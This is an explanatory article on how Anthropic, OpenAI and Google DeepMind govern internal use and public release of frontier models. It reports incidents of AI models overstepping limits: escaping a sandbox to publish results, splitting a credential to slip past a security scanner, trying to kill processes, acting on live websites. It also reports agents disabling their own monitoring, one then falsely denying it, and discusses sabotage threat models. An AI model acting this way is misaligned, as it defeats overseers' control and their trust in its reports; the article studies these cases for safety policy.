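日本時事新聞 reports that a model in internal use at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its AI. A coding agent that can ruin a customer's project could, inside OpenAI, damage software that every later model depends on.

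Much of the work AI agents do inside a company also shapes future models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work such as AI research, generating training data, testing models and maintaining core infrastructure. If an agent writes the safety tests for the next model and leaves out one that would have exposed a serious flaw, that model may already have passed the tests by the time the company switches the agent off a month later.

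Developers often let models do this work with high autonomy, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They also get less help finding mistakes than with a public model, whose failures customers and journalists notice.

### What can go wrong inside the company

The best-documented harm is a model taking unauthorised actions to finish its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry.

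In one internal test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. The task was a public contest in training small language models quickly. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up when they reached the same barrier.

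OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, since it only helped people train small models faster. But if the model had published OpenAI's source code instead, that leak would have been just as hard to reverse.

In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to look for other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never read the whole credential. Checking one action at a time did not catch the plan because each step could look acceptable on its own. The model had openly stated what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole record could easily have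 caught it. A model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

In these two cases the model was still pursuing the user's goal. A more serious possibility is sabotage, in which the model works against that goal. Anthropic is concerned about models that have wide access to sensitive systems, can deceive to some degree, and could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. METR adds that an agent might try to win human supporters through persuasion or coercion.

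Employees could also misuse an unrestricted model, for example to plan a crime. Company leaders could misuse it too, and they control many of the safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises the concern that internal models could concentrate power within a company, which background checks on junior staff would not prevent.

Finally, a company could use its models to speed up AI research while the public knows only about older ones. If it keeps each model internal for two months, and time horizons grow at the pace METR estimated in November 2026, its best model will have a time horizon about 1.5 times that of the best model it has released. Governments and other companies would then be preparing for models weaker than those the company is already using.

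### The case for acting before staff get access

METR argued in January 2025 that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also called for better internal monitoring, stronger whistleblower protections, and published company policies for handling dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. METR thought society probably would not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use extremely powerful AI.

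METR argues for disclosure partly because it lets people prepare. Its example is an image generator that can make photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be suspicious of a shocking photograph, even if they cannot use the model themselves.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, made a similar case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It pointed out that outside researchers understand internally deployed systems less well than any others. It also discussed whether internal use might be a loophole in rules meant to control the risks of advanced AI. If a rule applies only after release, a company that uses a model only internally might never have to follow it. Apollo acknowledged that it had little information about how companies deployed AI internally, so it could describe the possible dangers but not measure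 them.

Practice at the time varied. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes one answer that outside testers had finished testing for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment, and another that external safety tests had finished only afterwards. A company could therefore truthfully advertise outside testing before release even if its staff had already been using the model widely.

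Both arguments were largely about the future when METR and Apollo made them. By August 2026, models had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### The objection that internal use is itself a test

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is the best reason not to demand every safeguard in advance. The company's existing tests missed failures that appeared only when staff gave the model real work. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session so the user can check it. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had not seen the model seriously circumvent the new safeguards.

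A rule that banned internal use until the safeguards were complete might therefore have prevented OpenAI from finding out what was missing. But the company learned this safely only because it had limited and monitored the model's use from the start and could pause it. The experience supports requiring monitoring, restricted access and a way to stop the model before the first internal use, and better-tested safeguards before wider use.

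OpenAI's evidence for the repaired safeguards is fairly thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, and the repaired safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity, but in one of them the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI's internal monitoring also had gaps, as the Hugging Face breach in July showed.

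### Can a company rely on trusting its staff?

Another objection is that employees are few, identifiable and subject to background checks. This objection weakens as more employees get access. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would misuse a dangerous model, and each decides independently. If 50 people can use it, the chance that at least one would misuse it is about 0.5%. If 5,000 can, the chance is about 39%. Among a million public users, the same rate would give an expected 100 misusers. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why METR singles out *widespread* internal use.

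A company can reasonably use lighter safeguards against biological weapons misuse for a small internal group than for the public. Vetting should make employees less likely than strangers to try to build a weapon, and an employee who did try might still lack the skill or equipment. This reasoning does not apply to unauthorised actions by the model, because an agent may break out of its sandbox even when a trustworthy engineer has given it a harmless task.

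METR accepts that disclosure sometimes conflicts with security, since hiding a model's existence or abilities gives it some protection from thieves. But a company can explain how it decides whether to use a dangerous model internally and still withhold anything that would help someone steal it. It can also give sensitive details to the government or outside assessors, who could then check its judgment, although this would not help the public prepare.

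### What Google DeepMind requires

Google DeepMind separates misuse by people from the dangers of automated research and misalignment. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as one for biological weapons, the company does not require deployment safeguards for internal use. It considers its baseline controls, including background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with misuse by insiders, but continues to monitor for future risks of this kind.

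For automated research and misalignment, it has a stricter rule for "high-risk" internal deployments, those that could enable a severe threat. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. Before such a use begins, an internal governance body must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. At the critical levels, the assessment must include a safety case. The safeguards might include monitoring, audits, and limits on what the model can do.

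The rule can apply well before a model can automate research. Google DeepMind has a lower threshold for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. It periodically assesses the risk from these models, including from high-risk internal use, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable without them.

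It makes sense to base the rule on how a model is used, because a model that drafts memos cannot do as much damage as one that maintains the company's defences. But the boundary may be hard to enforce. Staff might start by asking a model for small pieces of code and gradually let it run whole experiments, without ever making a decision that feels like a high-risk deployment. An agent can also act far outside its assigned task, as OpenAI's model did.

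Google DeepMind promises a full capability assessment only before external release, so staff could be using a model for high-risk work before anyone finds that a review was necessary.

One of Google DeepMind's critical levels applies only after a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past as a result. A review triggered by this level therefore cannot come before that use begins. The company's alert thresholds and its lower threshold for evasive models might give an earlier warning. Without that warning, the review would come in time only for the next model.

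### From safeguards to disclosure at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy applied deployment safeguards to use both inside and outside the company. In October 2024, Anthropic kept that principle but allowed different safeguards for different users. Before general release, a model that needed ASL-3 protection had to pass intensive tests by people trying to break its safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted outside users, Anthropic instead required access controls and monitoring.

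That rule seems well suited to internal use. Access controls keep the group of users small, and monitoring can catch both a dishonest employee and a misbehaving model. Staff also do not have to wait for filters strong enough for public release. But the rule applied only to models that had reached a threshold, so its protection depended on Anthropic recognising in time that a model had reached it.

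Version 3.4, the current policy, has no equivalent condition for starting internal use. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It also plans systematic assessments of its models' alignment, but does not tie them to the day staff get access. The policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to review the alignment of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, though the executive in charge of the policy approves relevant deployment decisions.

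The clearest deadline is for disclosure, as Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly. The rule covers risks from automated research and from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It does not cover increased biological or chemical risk, which requires a separate analysis only when Anthropic releases the model publicly.

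The 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that a model is significantly riskier, not when staff first use it. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic takes six weeks to reach that conclusion, the analysis is due on 12 May, 72 days after use began. Anthropic sets no deadline for reaching the conclusion, so a slow or reluctant assessment gives it more time before it has to tell anyone.

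Anthropic also reviews some internal deployments later in its regular risk reports, including those of any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For decisions made between reports, it promises to explain how it made them and whether they still look reasonable given new information. Reports may be six months apart, and each can describe the situation as of up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic deployed a model internally just after one report's cut-off date, the regular review might not appear for about seven months, although the 30-day rule could require an earlier analysis.

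It makes sense to let a full analysis follow some internal use, because staff will then know more about how the model behaves in practice. Executives should also make future decisions more carefully if they know they will have to defend them. But the analysis cannot prevent sabotage that happens before it is published, so it works as a supplement to access controls and monitoring. Under the current policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether those are ready.

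Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are stricter. Where models could plausibly carry out damaging sabotage, it says a developer should make a strong argument that they will not. Early on, the developer might only need to show that its models are not capable enough to do so. Later it would probably need to restrict their access, review their code, monitor them, and find evidence that they are not inclined to deceive.

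Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, a company have an internal usage policy and controls that even its most privileged staff cannot bypass. It also warns that AI may by then be doing much of the research behind the safety argument. The company would have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence in their own favour.

### Tests before isolation ends at OpenAI

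On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described the most detailed conditions for internal use. Before a model leaves the research systems, staff test its alignment and how easily they can monitor it. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for example, is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as attempts to get around security restrictions. In others, staff replay past work with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves on realistic tasks.

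The long-running model had exposed a weakness in OpenAI's earlier tests, which did not resemble real use closely enough. These replays address that weakness, but they may still miss new behavior because people give a more capable model longer and more ambitious tasks than those in the old records.

OpenAI also applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to its staff as to the public, whereas Google DeepMind relies on baseline controls for misuse by insiders. The classifiers may block some legitimate work, but they make the company less dependent on every employee being honest. By default, staff who use Codex must also use a tool that examines potentially risky actions and sends them back to the user.

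After internal use begins, OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce, especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorized people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the safety review before each new stage covers the safeguards as well as the model.

OpenAI has described these conditions as its practice, not as part of the formal *Preparedness Framework*. The framework's rule for Critical models already covers internal use, because it applies during development. For less dangerous models, the November conditions protect internal use more clearly than the older policy does.

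The table compares what each company promises to have ready when staff start using a model.

| Rule | When it applies | Required before use by staff | May come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from October 2024 until version 3.0 | The model needs ASL-3 protection | Access controls and monitoring | Intensive attempts to break the safeguards, before general release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks | No specific safeguard tied to the start of use | Public analysis within 30 days of the finding |
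| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, misuse | The model reaches a misuse threshold | Baseline controls on staff | Deployment safeguards, before external release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, automated research and misalignment | The model reaches a threshold and the use is high-risk | Internal approval of the remaining risk | Updates based on monitoring and incidents |
| OpenAI, November 2026 practice | A frontier model leaves the research systems | Alignment and monitoring tests, classifiers, a safety review | Further tests, including outside tests of the most capable models, before release |

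### Failures disclosed in October 2026

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

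Some of these actions happened during evaluations, so safeguards that began only when staff started using the model for ordinary work would have missed them. Cutting off internet access before the evaluations would have prevented harm to outside websites, but it makes tests less realistic. As a compromise, a developer could test models on copies of websites and allow live access only when a test needs it.

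In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was already public, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. A simple limit on which websites a test could reach probably would have helped. A rule that begins only at a high capability threshold would not have, because the model did not need advanced hacking skills to send the tip.

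On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents show a limit of timing rules. A company can have its monitoring ready before internal use begins, pass the safety review, and lose part of that monitoring the following week because an agent changes a setting. The monitoring therefore has to be outside the agent's control, and the company has to keep checking that it works, because the false denial showed that an agent's own assurance is not enough.

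A few incidents with little lasting damage suggest that the easiest precautions should come first, but they don't prove that internal use is too dangerous to allow. Restricting an agent's permissions and separating it from its monitor take much less work than perfecting the model's alignment, and a company can do both before it knows how the model will behave.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has taken these precautions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes letting independent assessors inside a developer to examine how it monitors its agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and how well aligned its models are. METR has tried something similar at Anthropic. In a podcast recorded in May 2026, Wiblin said a tester spent three weeks inside the company imagining they were an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch an unauthorised AI deployment without getting caught.

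On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will run pilot assessments of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. An assessor who stays for weeks is more likely than a one-off reviewer to notice that a person or an AI agent has switched off a safeguard.

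## What must be in place before public release?

Public release lets anyone with an account use a model, whereas until then the developer chooses every user, including outside assessors. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI expects the number and variety of users, tasks and settings to grow all at once at release, and has to defend against people who try to make the model cause harm.

Most protections against misuse are needed before public release because they matter much less earlier. A filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon achieves little while only vetted staff use the model. It has to work properly from the day of release, since one person who finds a way around it can tell thousands of others.

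### From building safeguards to approving release

Google DeepMind assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. If the model reaches a threshold for misuse, staff develop safeguards against that danger. The safeguards it lists are training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, verifying users' identities, acting against abusive accounts and paying outsiders who report weaknesses. Staff then test the safeguards with automated tests and red teaming, in which people try to break them. They improve any safeguards that fail and test again.

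Next, staff estimate the risk that remains. They consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and how much the model might improve after the assessment. If the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the release may go ahead only after that decision. Staff can later revise the assessment in response to incidents and monitoring, and important changes to a safety case go back to the same body.

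Google DeepMind also considers other companies' models. If a rival's public model has reached the same danger level with weaker protections, releasing another one adds less risk, because an attacker would probably choose the easier model. But if the rival fixes its safeguards a month later, Google DeepMind's model may become the easiest target. An approval based on this comparison should therefore be reviewed whenever the rival changes its protections.

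OpenAI has a similar sequence for models that reach its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. These models need safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Staff first write a report on the model's capabilities. In a second report, they match each way the model could cause severe harm to the safeguards against it. For every safeguard, OpenAI chooses a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

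OpenAI sets stricter conditions than Google DeepMind for lowering its requirements in response to a rival. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind does not require public notice when it takes rivals' safeguards into account, so outsiders might not learn that a rival's weak protections had helped to justify a release.

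Neither company sets a minimum time for this work, but OpenAI starts on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It needs to start early because a finished model would otherwise have to wait while staff built its protections, and the pressure to release it would grow.

In November 2026, OpenAI said it also rechecks its most advanced models with an automated system that looks for ways past their safeguards, and has outsiders test the most capable ones. It said staff review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use to see whether the model's underlying behavior has changed. Outside testing creates a security problem because the testers may run dangerous experiments on their own computers. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its testing partners for this work.

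After release, OpenAI relies partly on investigations. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and for cases where the model itself misbehaved. Unlike a filter that checks one conversation at a time, they can combine evidence from several accounts. If someone splits a project across five accounts, each conversation may look harmless, but investigators may still find the pattern in time to stop the project, though by then the person already has some of the answers.

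### The first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, whose safeguards against misuse included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The new deployment safeguards added classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time. More powerful classifiers, which are too slow to run during a conversation, look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. It also exempted some users from the classifiers' restrictions. Under plans it published in October 2024, such users would first have to show that they were trustworthy and their work was beneficial.

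For security, those plans required more than one person to authorise access to the weights and made that access temporary. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights so that it could detect intruders who tried to access them.

Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had not ruled out ASL-2 being enough and was applying the stricter standard proactively. But Anthropic's policy left it less choice than this suggests. As the company noted in its announcement, a model also needs the higher standard if it has not yet been shown to be far enough below a threshold. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have had to delay the model or add the classifiers after public release.

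The rule applied to each model separately. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4 but released it under ASL-2. Before Anthropic could release a model that had passed the threshold, version 2 of the policy required it to activate ASL-3 and to do a follow-up assessment to check that the model did not need even stronger protection.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 security and deployment standards together, but in October 2024 many of the planned security measures were already in place while it was still building the deployment safeguards. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began implementing the standard because it expected that models in the near future might require it.

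A launch date is the right deadline for classifiers that guard against misuse by the public, but it is too late for security, because Opus 4's weights existed before its launch on 22 May. The model's training data included web pages up to March 2025, so the finished weights were less than three months old at launch, though earlier checkpoints were older. How well Anthropic protected them before launch depends on when each security measure began to work, and the single activation date for classifiers and security does not show that. Eight days before launch, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

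### Where release begins

A rule that applies "before release" must define release, because many models reach outsiders gradually. Google DeepMind has an exemption for the smallest step, which is giving access to a small number of trusted testers. They can use a model that has not had a full capability assessment once the governance body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a danger level. Staff therefore assume the model has reached that level instead of measuring its capabilities, and rely on the choice of testers to keep the risk low.

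The exemption is a reasonable tradeoff for ten carefully chosen researchers, but less so as the group grows, and Google DeepMind does not say how many testers count as "a small number". Its safety also depends on the testers' own security, since someone who steals a tester's login gets the same access.

Companies often give selected business partners access next. Google DeepMind still treats this as an external deployment that needs approval, but the small scale counts in favour of approving it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy instead put sufficiently trusted outside users under the same lighter rule as the company's own staff.

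Updates to a public model make it harder to say what counts as a new release. A company may release several improved versions under the same name, none of them much better than the last. If each of five updates raises a model's test scores by 5%, the fifth version scores about 28% higher than the original (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). Google DeepMind accounts for this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the comparison includes all the small gains since then.

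OpenAI applies its framework to incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but it does not specify which earlier version staff should compare them with. It also recognises that the danger can change while the model stays the same. For example, customers who are allowed to fine-tune a model may be able to train away its refusals. OpenAI therefore requires a new assessment when such a change means its existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

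Publishing the weights is one of OpenAI's examples of such a change, and the one a company cannot correct later. Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the download. If a company finds a better safeguard a week after release, it can add it to the copies it runs and to future downloads, but not to the copies people already have.

The tests before such a release also need to be harder. OpenAI tries to match what an attacker could do, so if it plans to publish the weights, its testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Even then, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. The company can strengthen the safeguards on an online service when that happens, but for downloadable weights the original safety margin has to cover every later improvement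 in technique.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by offering a model as a service first and publishing the weights later. In the meantime, it can see how people try to misuse the model and what they manage to get from it. Waiting delays the benefits of open weights, such as independent research. Even a year of observation may not be enough for a model that is close to a threshold.

### Limiting the users or limiting the abilities

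Staged release lets a company gain experience with a model before making it available to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both used staged release in 2026 for models with strong hacking abilities, but in different ways.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, starting with about 40 companies in April. This protection depended on keeping everyone else out, but outsiders reportedly gained access on the first day. The access list still kept the number of unauthorised users small.

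OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but gave its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities only to a small group of testers at first. It planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in the life sciences, where approved researchers can use a model called Rosalind.

Under this approach, every user talks to a model that has the dangerous ability, and the safeguards have to stop them from using it. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks meant to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

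OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and later investigation. If a classifier independently caught 95% of what got past the refusals, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall to about 4%. But real layers are rarely independent, because the same disguise may fool both, and attackers do not stop at ten attempts. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky, so repeated attempts can make later ones harder.

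OpenAI had to prepare for unauthorised actions by Astra itself as well as for misuse. At launch, OpenAI also began monitoring for such actions whenever people outside the company used Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends.

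These limits also hold back people who want to protect their systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will prevent some legitimate work on finding weaknesses, at a time when AI is also helping attackers. A hospital's security team outside the programme might have to wait while a large technology company gets full access. That is a reason to move through the stages quickly and to vet many more defenders instead of opening the strongest abilities to everyone.

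Anthropic later combined access lists with classifiers. It offers Mythos 5 by invitation and Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader classifiers, to the public. A failed access list gives a few outsiders a powerful model, whereas a classifier failure might let anyone with an account exploit the weakness until the company repairs it. It therefore makes sense to keep the most dangerous abilities behind both safeguards.

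Staging works as a timing rule only if the company decides in advance what conditions must be met before the next group gets access. OpenAI announced the order of access to Astra's hacking abilities, testers first and then Daybreak Blue, but did not announce any test result required before the second step. Without such a condition, a company can widen access because a certain number of weeks have passed or because customers are asking for it.

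### Late reports and late protections

A company can have its safeguards ready on time and still publish its safety report late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and within days people could use it for free. About three weeks later, Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Google told TechCrunch that it had not published one at launch because it considered the release experimental.

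For three weeks, the public could use the model but could not check what Google had found. The delay does not prove that Google tested the model late or released it without adequate protection. But calling the model "experimental" did not change who had access. If a company can use that label to postpone its report while anyone can use the model, it effectively chooses when release begins.

The following month, OpenAI promised to publish more regularly. According to The Decoder, it planned to release its reports on capabilities and safeguards alongside each new model. Timely reports would not ensure thorough testing, however, and OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

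OpenAI kept to the schedule for Astra. It described the main safeguards and remaining risks on 1 September, then released the model two days later with the full system card, a detailed report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In its November account, OpenAI says that preparing any of its most advanced models for release includes a system card. California's Senate Bill 53 now also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it.

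Publication on the day of release lets customers and researchers judge a model as soon as they can use it, but gives them no chance to object beforehand. Publishing an outline two days earlier is not much better. Outside testers with earlier access to the model can raise problems while the company can still fix them, so their access matters more for a launch's safety than the publication date does.

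Anthropic's regular risk reports follow a different schedule. The report it published on 14 August 2026 covered its models and actions up to 15 July, 30 days earlier. Anthropic had introduced such cut-off dates in July to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes. A cut-off is reasonable for a report on the company's overall risk, but a model released in those 30 days needs its own analysis at launch. Anthropic promises that analysis if the model is significantly more capable.

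## What happens if the safeguards are not ready?

A developer may not have finished the required safeguards by launch day, or by the point in a training run where its own rule requires it to stop. It then has six options: pause, continue under temporary protections, restrict how people use the model, delete the weights, accept the risk, or change the rule. Since February 2026, Anthropic's choice has depended partly on what its competitors are doing.

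### What each option achieves

A pause stops a model from becoming more dangerous and gives staff time to finish the safeguards, but the latest checkpoint could still be stolen because it stays on the company's servers. A pause also lets rivals get ahead. Rivals' time horizons would grow about 1.3-fold during a six-week pause and about tenfold during a year-long one, at the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR estimated in November 2026. A leading company could probably pause for six weeks without losing its place among the leaders, but it could lose that place if it paused long enough to build SL4 security from scratch, which may take years.

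The company can keep a model from the public, or block all questions in a field, while staff improve the filters. These restrictions protect against misuse, but they do not stop someone from stealing the model.

Deletion is the only option that ends the risk of the model being stolen later, provided staff find every copy. It also wastes the money spent on training. But the company keeps its data, code and methods, so it can train a similar model once its security is ready.

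The company can also decide that the benefits of going ahead justify the risk, or that the rule was wrong. Early rules were based on guesses about how harm would happen, and some were worth changing. But a change made just before a rule takes effect is harder to trust. For example, eight days before activating its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic stopped requiring it to protect against sophisticated insiders.

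### Interim measures under Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy to approve interim measures if a model needed ASL-3 protection that was not ready. These measures had to give the same assurance as the full standard but be faster or simpler to put in place. For a model in use, staff might block some answers, switch to a weaker model for questions in the dangerous field, or make the automatic monitoring more sensitive. To protect the model's weights, they might move them to an isolated network used for nothing else.

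A quick measure can be as safe as the full standard if the company accepts a less useful model. A filter that blocks every question about viruses is easier to build than one that allows legitimate researchers' questions. A single isolated network is easier to defend than dozens of research systems, but researchers can do much less with a model stored there.

If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold. It would delete any weights it could not protect. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely. It promised to act "promptly" but set no specific deadline.

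The rule for training was stricter than the rule for existing models, which Anthropic could keep offering under interim measures. Once Anthropic had paused a training run because the new model had become as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, it would resume only when it had implemented the full standard and established that this was sufficient for the new model. On that wording, interim measures were not enough to lift the pause. This gave everyone waiting for the next model a reason to help the security team. Anthropic also promised to warn staff that such pauses could happen and to run exercises to prepare for them.

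### Delay that depends on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped these provisions in February. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes three situations in which Anthropic takes on a commitment because of competitors' behavior. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

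In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company four months ahead would therefore delay for about four months at most, which is probably too short to build SL4 security.

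In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic will then delay, if necessary, until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If Anthropic were 80% confident about each of four competitors, and its judgments were independent, it would be only about 41% confident about all four (0.8⁴).

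In the third situation, a competitor has a single safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything. OpenAI's system for stopping its models within 35 seconds might be an example.

A more ordinary situation falls between the first two, where several companies are close together and none can be sure how well the others protect their models. Anthropic has no duty to delay in this case. Since April it has said in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision open. Doubt about a model's abilities led to stronger safeguards under the 2025 policy, whereas the current policy leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is unsure about competitors.

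Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already create, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

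If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which otherwise needs only the two executives' approval. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares, the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up most of the board. This makes its approval a serious check, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The check may also come late, because it applies to reports that Anthropic publishes only every three to six months.

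OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take rivals into account, but they start from different positions.

| Company | Without evidence about rivals | Evidence that changes this | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed duty to delay | A clear lead, or strong safeguards at every relevant rival | Anthropic must delay until its own case is strong enough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its normal safeguards apply | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, but must say so and stay above the rival's level |
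| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | It applies the recommended security, or judges other security adequate | Similar models elsewhere with equal or weaker protection | Google DeepMind may accept its existing security, or treat a release as adding little risk |

OpenAI's clause is the best protected against a race to the bottom. If every developer followed it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. A single developer that didn't follow it could still lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. The clause applies whether a rival has released a dangerous model or only developed one, so OpenAI could in principle use it to relax its requirements during training.

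If a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments where this would help. This could give officials time to prepare, but it would not make the model safer.

### Should a careful developer stop alone?

Anthropic made the February change mainly because it feared that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would take the lead. Anthropic also suggested in its announcement that one company might not be able to put the highest safeguards in place alone. RAND's finding that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies supports this.

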